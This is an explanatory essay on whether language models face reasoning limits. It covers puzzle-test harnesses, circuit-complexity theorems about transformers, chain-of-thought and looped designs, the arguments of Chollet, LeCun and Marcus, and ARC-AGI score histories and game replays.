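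The most telling follow-up, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), changed the harness. It tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The model was given the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Software kept track of the discs, collected several answers for each move and chose the one that led the vote by a set margin. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Because the software tracked the discs and selected the moves, this isn't evidence that the small model could solve the puzzle alone. It does show that the collapse at ten discs came from asking for the whole list of moves at once, with no way to catch a slip, and that a weak model can contribute to a very long chain of correct steps when software keeps track of the puzzle.

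The models Apple tested date from early 2025, so their scores shouldn't be read as those of current systems. The closest comparison for 2026 models is ARC-AGI-3, whose games require a player to discover the rules before planning, whereas the Tower of Hanoi states them at the start. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the adapter and without a code interpreter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. With access to a computer, Opus 5 wrote its own search programs for nearly every game, and a search program for the Tower of Hanoi is far simpler. These results don't measure how many moves a 2026 model could write out without using a program before its first mistake. Measuring that would require rerunning Apple's puzzles.

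### What to change before calling a score a limit

A tester who gets a low or flat score can try five changes, listed here starting with those that alter the meaning of the score least. The tester should keep the same questions and make one change at a time. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed, as with OpenAI's 25 points.

1. Restore the memory. Check that the model's reasoning and the whole history, or a good summary of it, reach the next step. In Sol's case this nearly tripled the score and saved money. A single matrix puzzle has no next step, so there the tester can skip this.

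2. Allow more time. Raise the reasoning effort and the output limit until the score stops rising, and work out beforehand whether a correct answer fits within the limit. Published scores don't always come from the highest setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because it had little time.

3. Change the input format. Give the same puzzles as pictures and as text, since o1 Pro's score on the Mensa Norway puzzles differed by 36 points between the two. Asking the model to copy the grid before solving it is a cheap check. If the copy is wrong, the failure may have nothing to do with reasoning.

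4. Add tools, starting with a code interpreter. Report this score separately, because it describes a model with a computer. If the purpose is to compare the model with people, they should have a computer too.

5. Allow more attempts. Berman's Opus 5 went from 96.2% to 99.3% when he counted the better of two tries. A model that completes a game half the time will complete it at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time, so the average of single attempts belongs beside any best-of-five score. If the model succeeds even occasionally, without help from the answer key, the puzzle is within its abilities and the problem is reliability. It also matters who picks the winning attempt. A model that can recognise its own correct answer has solved the puzzle, whereas one that needs the tester to choose has only produced a list with the answer somewhere in it.

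## Judging the mathematical proofs about what transformers cannot compute

For some tasks, a mathematical proof could show that improving the test conditions won't raise a low score. If no choice of parameters lets a transformer perform a task, longer training won't help, and a plateau on that task will never end. Computer scientists have been proving such theorems since about 2020, and they are the strongest support for the claim that the design itself has a limit. The theorems are sound, but the best-known one covers a model that has to answer without writing anything down first, and the leading models of 2026 don't work that way.

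### Why the number of layers limits serial steps

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at once. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then does arithmetic on the result. One layer can combine information from thousands of tokens in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of an earlier one usually has to happen in the next layer. A model with 80 layers therefore does roughly 80 rounds of calculation before it outputs its next token, whether the input has 50 tokens or 50,000.

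Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from its input to its output, so it equals the number of rounds. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

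*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main results. The central one is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. Limited precision means that the number of bits used for each number inside the model is proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log n is about 20.

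The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The hardest operation is averaging over n positions, and majority gates can do that at a fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so stacking their circuits gives a total depth that doesn't grow with the input.

The theorem still applies to wider models, which use more numbers per token. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a model stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a fixed power of the input length.

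### Tracking five shuffled cards

Suppose five cards lie in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone gives a list of shuffles:

1. Swap the first two cards. The order is now B A C D E.
2. Move the last card to the front, which gives E B A C D.
3. Reverse the first three cards, which gives A B E C D.

The task is to read a list of n shuffles and report the final order. A person can do it by keeping the current order in mind while reading. A transformer that has to answer immediately receives the whole list at once and must combine all the shuffles in a fixed number of rounds.

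The combined effect of n shuffles of five cards can be found in log₂ n rounds instead of n. Any two neighbouring shuffles have the same effect as some single shuffle, and since five cards have only 120 possible rearrangements, a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every pair. Merging neighbours in parallel reduces 1,024 shuffles to 512, then to 256, and to a single shuffle after ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows as the list gets longer. Problems that circuits can solve in this way, with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n, make up a class called NC1, which includes everything in TC0.

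Some kinds of shuffle have a shortcut. If every shuffle moves some cards from the front to the back, the solver can add up how many cards moved in total and take the remainder after division by five. Majority gates are good at counting, so this version is in TC0. Arbitrary shuffles of four cards also break down into a few stages of counting. Five is the smallest number of cards for which arbitrary shuffles can't be broken down this way.

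In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the five-card problem is as hard as anything in NC1. If fixed-depth circuits could solve it for lists of every length, they could solve every other NC1 problem too, including evaluating logical formulas with brackets nested to any depth. Most complexity theorists don't believe fixed-depth circuits can do this.

The difficulty disappears if the model can write down the order after each shuffle. It needs only the second line and the third shuffle to write the third line in the example. The thousandth line is no harder than the third, so the model can work through 1,000 shuffles in 1,000 easy steps.

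### Whether the assumption behind the theorem still stands

The five-card limit therefore depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which nobody had proved as of August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, as open. Because P contains NC1, a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also show that TC0 differs from P. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) adds that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

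The date matters because AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their titles mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1. The following month Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the most important result of the year in its field. That theorem is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, and it doesn't settle whether TC0 differs from NC1.

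The history of the exponential-time hypothesis is another reason for caution about relying on the unproved assumption. Two researchers proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and others based many results on it. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The refutation doesn't make it more likely that TC0 equals NC1, but it shows that experts can rely on a false assumption of this kind for 27 years. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, a wide enough transformer with a fixed number of layers could track the cards.

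One limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers can't reliably follow a certain chain of L lookups, each depending on the last, if the prompt is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated how long the prompt must be for real models. For a Qwen model with 28 layers, the proof guarantees failure only for prompts of at least about 10^(10^34) tokens. No test prompt is anywhere near that long, so this theorem can't explain any test score.

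### What writing out steps adds

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n.

| Steps written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
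| No limit | Anything a computer can |

Most of these results are in Kolaitis and Sengupta. The statement about regular languages is from *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible chains of that length. For an input of 1,000 symbols, it is about ten steps. If each step writes a 0 or a 1, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and find the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. It doesn't have to produce the steps one after another, so its depth stays fixed.

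With about n steps, the model can write one line for each symbol it reads. A regular language is a set of inputs that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in a single pass. One example is the set of all lists of shuffles that return five cards to their original order, since the machine only has to store which of the 120 possible orders is current.

A transformer can solve every problem in P with a polynomial number of steps because it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes a log of every move. At each step it adds up the past moves to find where the machine is, searches the log for the last time the machine was at that place, and reads off the symbol it left there. A fixed number of layers can do all of this. A program that runs for a million steps takes about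 a million log entries.

P covers most of what people mean by a problem a computer can solve exactly. So for a model that can write as much as it needs, these theorems no longer imply a reasoning limit that matters for IQ-style tests. Citing the TC0 theorem against a reasoning model leaves out one of the theorem's conditions.

The results in the table also assume that the model knows the position of each token. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original transformer design without that information and with fixed precision. Such a model can count how many times each token occurs, up to some maximum, but can't tell what order the tokens came in. It couldn't track the cards even if it generated more tokens, because its output eventually falls into a loop. Real language models do have position information, so this result is no reason to doubt them,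 but it shows how much a theorem about "transformers" can depend on a detail in its definitions.

### How many steps a task needs

Even when a model can solve a problem in principle, the solution may still be long. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task that can be pictured as two pieces of string with numbered knots. The model gets a jumbled list of which knots are next to each other, one end of a string, and two candidates for the other end. It has to pick the candidate on the same string.

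The analysis treats each written step as looking up the neighbours of one knot. If each string has 100 links, 99 lookups always give the answer. With 49 or fewer, the model has exactly a 50% chance of being right, whatever strategy it uses. Voting among a thousand such attempts doesn't help, because each is no better than a random guess.

The one-lookup rule is a simplification, because several layers can in principle follow more than one link at a time. But Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a more general result under an assumption like the one about NC1. They show that one chain of polynomial length can solve this kind of problem, whereas a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing as the problem grows. Their experiments with small transformers and an open reasoning model showed the same trade-off. At some lengths, shortening the allowed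 chain slightly meant that many more attempts were needed.

Testers can easily overlook the need for serial work when they increase test-time compute. If a task needs 10,000 tokens of serial work and the output limit is 5,000, running the model a hundred times may produce a flat score that looks like a limit of the model's design. Doubling the output limit would use less compute and might let the model solve the task.

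The minimum number of written steps also depends on the architecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a minimum for standard attention and shows that a hybrid of attention and DeltaNet layers can manage with fewer. DeltaNet layers keep a running memory that they update with each token, much as a person keeps the current order of the cards in mind. The comparison between the two designs isn't perfectly even, because the hybrid in the proof uses a restricted kind of attention.

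### Looped and latent designs

Another way to get more serial steps is to use a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token, feeding the block's output back in as input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log₂ n loops are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of length n, and so to solve the five-card problem for lists of any length. The model merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as in the ten-round method for 1,024 shuffles.

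The same construction gives a result for ordinary models with a fixed number of layers. A transformer built for inputs of up to n symbols needs

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, a model can handle about 64 symbols without writing anything, and with 80 layers about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) So a fixed number of layers does impose a limit on the card problem, if TC0 and NC1 differ, but for a large model that limit may be far beyond any list a tester would use.

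The paper's numbers are even larger for graph connectivity, the general version of the string problem. According to its introduction, 80 layers are enough for graphs with 2.1 billion points. However, for a graph with n points, the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space. A graph with only 128 points needs about two million of them, so the 2.1 billion figure has no practical meaning.

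A long enough chain of thought can solve the hardest problems in P, but a logarithmic number of loops can't, unless most complexity theorists are wrong about another open question.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written chains of thought with looped models and a method called Coconut. Coconut feeds the model's internal numbers back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. Suppose a calculation has 1,023 operations arranged like a knockout tournament with ten rounds. A chain of thought writes out the operations one by one, so it needs about 1,000 steps. A looped model or Coconut can do a whole round at a time, so it needs about ten steps, provided it is wide enough to hold all the intermediate results.

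Written steps have one advantage over looping, because the software picks each token partly at random. Xu and Sato prove that random choices let a chain of thought estimate how many solutions certain problems have, in cases where a looped model without randomness probably can't. Neither method is better at everything, and both get past the TC0 limit while keeping most of the transformer design. A claim that "the transformer" has reached its limit should therefore state whether the model is allowed to write out steps or loop, and how many times.

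### What the theorems imply for small puzzles

The TC0 theorem is about what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a matrix puzzle has nine cells and rarely more than five rules. For inputs up to any fixed size, some fixed-depth circuit can solve any given problem, because it could in principle contain a list of all possible inputs and their answers. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a three-by-three puzzle is too hard for a transformer. The list of answers might be enormous, though, so this argument doesn't show that a practical model can solve the puzzle.

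ARC-AGI grids are larger, with up to 900 cells, and some tasks could require many steps that each depend on the one before. For example, a task might ask whether two cells lie in the same winding corridor, which could be more than 450 cells long. A model that has to answer at once might well fail. A reasoning model can follow the corridor cell by cell in a few hundred steps, which is well within its usual output length.

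The theorems also concern the worst case, so a circuit that gives one wrong answer in a billion doesn't count as solving the problem, even though it would get a perfect score on any test people have time to run. A test score is closer to an average over typical puzzles.

People who claim that AI reasoning has a limit mostly cite the scores of reasoning models, and the TC0 theorem doesn't apply to those. It can't explain their slow progress on TrackingAI's offline puzzles in 2025 and 2026, or why accuracy collapsed for some of them on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The theorem fits the 2024 plateau somewhat better, because scores jumped with o1, which writes long chains of thought. But o1 was also trained in a new way, so the jump doesn't show how much the extra serial steps contributed.

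### Experiments with tasks that need serial steps

If a proof shows that no choice of parameters lets a transformer design perform a task, then no trained model of that design can perform it. A proof that suitable parameters exist is weaker evidence about real systems, because training may never find them. Only experiments can show how close trained models come to what the design can represent.

They come quite close for the card problem. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million lists of shuffles, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The models had to report the result after every shuffle without writing intermediate steps. The researchers then measured how far into a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate.

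| Change to the model | Length it could handle, from the fitted line |
|---|---|
| From 6 to 24 layers, width 512 | From about 23 shuffles to about 310 |
| From width 128 to width 1,024, 6 layers | From about 9 shuffles to about 30 |

Each doubling of the length required about 4.8 extra layers, compared with 4 in the theoretical construction. This is good evidence that the limit on serial steps affects real networks at ordinary lengths. Someone who made these models wider but not deeper would have seen scores nearly level off, and might have mistaken this for a limit on what any transformer can learn.

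Kurtulush tested three ready-made language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer almost at once in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Test | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 14% to 40% | 74% to 94% |
| MATH, competition problems | 5% to 32% | 63% to 87% |
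| MMLU, general knowledge | 69% to 82% | 71% to 84% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 82% to 95% | 86% to 95% |

Writing out steps greatly improved accuracy in mathematics but hardly at all on questions that mostly require knowledge. Accuracy fell as problems required more steps when the models didn't write them out, but stayed roughly level when they did. The models are small and a generation or two old, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but the pattern is what one would expect if serial steps were the bottleneck.

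The TC0 theorem doesn't explain these results, though. Kurtulush labels the arithmetic problems "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in P, but that term describes a family of problems that can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps. Even the smallest model in the study has 28 layers, more than three for each step, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to fail. The models probably failed because their training had never taught them to do that much arithmetic without writing it out.

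### Addition and parity

Some accounts of the theorems are overstated. Yuan and colleagues write that transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot compute multi-digit addition, although addition is well inside TC0.

A solver can work out all the carries in a long addition in parallel, even though schools teach it as a serial process in which each carry depends on the column to the right. Take 2,748 + 1,256. The units add up to 14, so they create a carry. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so each of them passes on any carry it receives. To find out whether a carry reaches the thousands, the solver looks for the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9 and checks whether it creates a carry. Here that is the units column, which does, so the thousands digit is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the sum is 4,004. The solver can check every column at the same time, so the number of rounds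 is fixed for numbers of any length. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the mistakes that language models make in long additions.

The same survey says that transformers with realistic precision are fundamentally limited in representing parity and majority. Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Circuits in TC0 can compute both, since they contain majority gates and can compute parity by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* notes that the early proofs that ruled out parity apply to "unique hard attention", in which each position draws on exactly one other position. Commercial models use a softer kind that averages over many positions.

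In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity. Merrill and Sabharwal show how seven layers can compute the remainder when one small whole number is divided by another. A model can therefore also compute parity by counting the 1s and using those layers to find the remainder when the count is divided by two.

Parity is hard mostly because it is hard to learn. If a network is training on random strings of 100 bits and has learned to take account of 99 bits in each string, it is still right only half the time, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and decides the answer. Training relies on partial progress improving the network's score, which doesn't happen here. Chain of thought makes parity easier, as it does card tracking, because the model can write "odd" or "even" after each bit. A trained model that fails at parity without writing out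 steps may therefore need a different training method, and its failure doesn't show that the design can't represent the answer.

Yuan and colleagues also cite test scores as evidence of a barrier. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and they attribute that score to the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The theorems don't distinguish between the two models, so they can't explain the earlier one's much lower score.

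## Judging the argument that language models cannot solve new kinds of problem

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC-AGI test, argues that a base model can only reuse patterns from its training, so it will fail at new kinds of problem however large it gets. More layers or more written steps wouldn't answer this objection on their own. Unlike the theorems about transformers, his claim is about how trained models behave, so test scores can count for or against it. The ARC-AGI scores support his claim about base models, but they count against extending it to all language models, because reasoning models have now solved nearly everything in all three tests.

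### Chollet's argument

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first test, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with practice. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula comes down to this:

intelligence = average over many tasks of D / (P + E)

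D is the difficulty of getting from what the system already knows to what the task requires. P is the relevant knowledge built into the system, and E is the relevant information it takes in while it learns. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game that is equally far from what each already knew. Both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. P + E is 20 for the first player and 1,000 for the second, so on this game the first counts as 50 times as intelligent.

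By the end of 2024, Chollet pictured a base language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt makes the model fetch the program that fits best and run it, which ARC Prize calls "memorize, fetch, apply". With enough training data, such a model can become very good at any familiar task. A new task needs a program that isn't in the store, so the system has to build it out of old ones during the test. In Chollet's account, base models lacked a way to do that.

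If the argument is right, making base models larger should raise their ARC-AGI scores only a little, and systems that build or adjust a solution during the test should score much higher.

### LeCun's and Marcus's arguments

People often quote Chollet together with Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, but the three disagree about what is missing.

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops a different kind of AI. One of his arguments is about error. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

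P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. LeCun concluded that long chains of reasoning would fail and that no small change to the design would fix this.

His other argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training networks to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen after each possible action. A system with such a world model could plan by simulating actions before taking one. In an interview the same year, he said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering questions of this kind correctly little more than a year later.

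Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only near their training examples. In one of his demonstrations, a network learned to copy binary numbers from examples such as 0110 and 1010, which all ended in 0. When given 0111, it changed the last digit to 0. A person who had seen the same examples would copy it correctly. Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine a neural network with a part that manipulates explicit symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he predicted that larger networks alone wouldn't reason reliably. In 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, since they did better when they could run code.

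If a language model worked out an unfamiliar game from a few moves, without a code interpreter, the result would challenge LeCun and Marcus more than Chollet. Chollet could accept it, provided the model built its solution while playing. LeCun would have to explain how a system that writes one token at a time kept its errors from building up, and Marcus would have to explain how it succeeded without a separate symbolic part.

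### The scores on the three tests

The table shows the main steps in the record. Most scores come from ARC Prize, and all are for hidden tasks. The May 2025 o3 score comes from the paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
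| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best model at launch | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The first two rows fit Chollet's prediction about base models. Developers scaled up their models for four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and the score rose by only five percentage points. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, did better without a language model, solving about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search over hand-written functions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the base models of early 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, but gives no scores for them. GPT-4o could already write out steps when prompted to, so a shortage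 of steps can't fully explain its 5% score.

The o3 scores went against the broader claim that language models can't handle new problems. Chollet accepted this at once. In the same ARC Prize article that describes his "memorize, fetch, apply" account, he wrote that OpenAI's o-series models had fixed the inability to recombine knowledge. He also wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". That line is easy to misread, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, o3 is a language model with further training that writes a long chain of thought. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains with the help of an evaluator, but labeled this as speculation. The training and the use of computation during the test had clearly changed.

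Chollet's prediction that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 also held, since the version OpenAI released got 3%. But that score was not the limit of reasoning models, since GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% 14 months later. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in just over five months. The last two scores in the table depend on a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, but Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness was also far above any earlier score.

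LeCun's formula describes these systems poorly. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on a single ARC-AGI-1 task. Under the formula, a chain that long would have even a 50% chance of success only if the error rate were about one token in 200,000. But the formula assumes that a wrong step is never corrected, and reasoning models do correct their mistakes. A longer chain gives them more chances to do so, as well as more chances to make mistakes. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and re-examines the layout.

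The ARC-AGI tests provide little evidence for or against LeCun's argument about physical knowledge, because their designers kept almost all such knowledge out of the puzzles. Most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from misread pictures. These errors are more relevant and fit his view that current models understand scenes poorly, but they don't show that the networks he proposes would do better.

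### How models lost the games in spring 2026

When scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still under 1%, ARC Prize's staff looked into why by examining 160 replays from GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. They wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026, reports three common kinds of error.

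The most common mistake was to notice what a move does without working out how it helps reach the goal. In a game called cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a small picture in the corner. Opus had identified the key that rotates the bucket by its fourth move and the key that pours the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan to aim the bucket and then pour.

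In the second kind of error, the two models mistook a game for a famous one, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the famous game's controls. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand. This is close to what Chollet's account predicts, since the model retrieved a stored program that fitted the picture but missed the rule.

The third kind of error was winning a level for the wrong reason. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win despite this mistake. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. A tester who counted only completed levels would have credited Opus with understanding it didn't have.

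The two models also failed in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, right or wrong. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea among several others but did not commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it mentioned the mirror effect but kept returning to Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

These replays are weaker evidence about reasoning than they look, because the harness at the time deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. A player who forgets each idea after every move will also notice effects without building a plan, and will keep starting again with new theories. At least in the game cd82, much of the failure came from lost memory, since that is the game GPT-5.6 Sol finished once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

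Poor memory doesn't explain the third kind of error as easily. Opus kept its mistaken theory about teleporting in the second level of ka59 and didn't test it. The foundation doesn't report how many errors were of each kind, so it is hard to say how much higher the low scores would have been with better memory. GPT-5.5's normal runs returned no reasoning, so the staff got its traces from a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, and it may have played differently in that mode.

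### How GPT-6 Astra played

Four months later, ARC Prize examined replays of GPT-6 Astra, and the findings were very different from those in the spring. Astra represented each game with a small set of symbols. In one game with arms that grow and shrink, its notes recorded the length of each arm, which cell to click to change it, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another, it tracked the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything.

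Opus had learned what the keys in cd82 did but failed to turn that into a plan. Astra's notes record what each control does, then list the moves in order. The foundation had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and had more information in each line.

In the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer moves per level. The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom the foundation hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. The foundation had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, even when systems could finish the games. But it now finds that a leading model tends either to miss a game's mechanics or to play about as efficiently as a person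 once it has learned them.

However, the symbolic notes and the 96% come from different harnesses. The notes are visible because the Standard harness keeps only what a model writes down. In the other harness, the foundation cannot see the preserved reasoning. Astra may well have used the same notation there, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

The result partly supports Marcus, because Astra manipulated explicit symbols, which he has always said good reasoning requires. But the language model produced those symbols itself, as text. It had no code interpreter in these runs, and the foundation hadn't attached a symbolic program to it. OpenAI hasn't published the full design of its recent models, so Astra might contain a component that outsiders don't know about. If it doesn't, Marcus was right about the method but wrong that a language model needs a separate component to carry it out.

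With a computer, Astra came closer to the hybrid that Marcus recommends. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then programs to handle combat, predict where the patrols would move, and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize, introducing a research meeting in October 2026, described leading systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic", which fairly describes a model that writes its own solver.

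Whether Astra is efficient in Chollet's sense depends on which experience counts in the denominator of his formula. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves made in the game, and by that measure Astra beats the typical tester. Chollet's 2019 definition also counts relevant experience from before the test. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, its intelligence by that definition could still be low. The testers had relevant experience too, since many had probably played video games for years. Nobody has measured this experience for Astra or the testers, so a supporter and a critic of Chollet can interpret the same result differently.

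Comparing costs gives yet another result. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so this gap is a poor basis for any claim about what the design can do.

### What small and offline systems show about scale

Astra's result doesn't show whether solving new problems takes a model of that size. The ARC Prize contests are better evidence on this, because entries run on modest hardware without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Prize winners also have to publish their code.

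The method that won in 2024 and 2025 was test-time training, in which a system goes on learning during the test. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind. For a task with three example pairs, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The software makes copies of each pair in all eight rotations and reflections, which turns three pairs into 24. Other changes to the grids add more.
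2. It trains a small set of extra parameters on these copies and leaves the rest of the model alone.
3. The adapted model judges possible answers to the test grid in several rotated versions, and the software picks the answer that is most probable across all of them.

Test-time training produces a model specialized for one puzzle. In 2024 it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, ten times GPT-4o's score, with a much smaller model. This directly tested Chollet's second prediction, and the result was what he expected.

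Chollet and colleagues treat test-time training as one example of a refinement loop, which repeatedly uses feedback to make a program slightly better. In other loops the program is text. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman had a language model write plain English instructions for turning each input grid into its output grid. The instructions that did well on the example pairs became the starting point for the next round. This method scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at 8.42 dollars per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. A similar loop by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model, but the cost per task rose from 81 cents to 31 dollars.

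Some very small models can solve some of these tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the foundation's paper prize in 2025, has 7 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth the size of that year's winning contest entry. It starts with a guess at the answer grid and improves it up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

A standard design can do nearly as well as that network's looping one. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde trained an ordinary transformer with 28 million parameters from scratch on the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 27.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which Vakde states beat every language model that doesn't write out reasoning. An improved version, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, took an hour and a half on one graphics card. A tiny transformer can do better on these puzzles than base models did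 if it learns from the examples in each task, so the transformer design wasn't what held those models back.

These small systems can only do ARC puzzles, and they still had trouble with the harder test, where Vakde's second model scored 7%. Xinwang Chen (2026), who built another network with 7 million parameters, lists counting, comparison and combining several steps as its remaining weaknesses. By December 2026, according to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above the 24% that won the 2025 contest on the private tasks.

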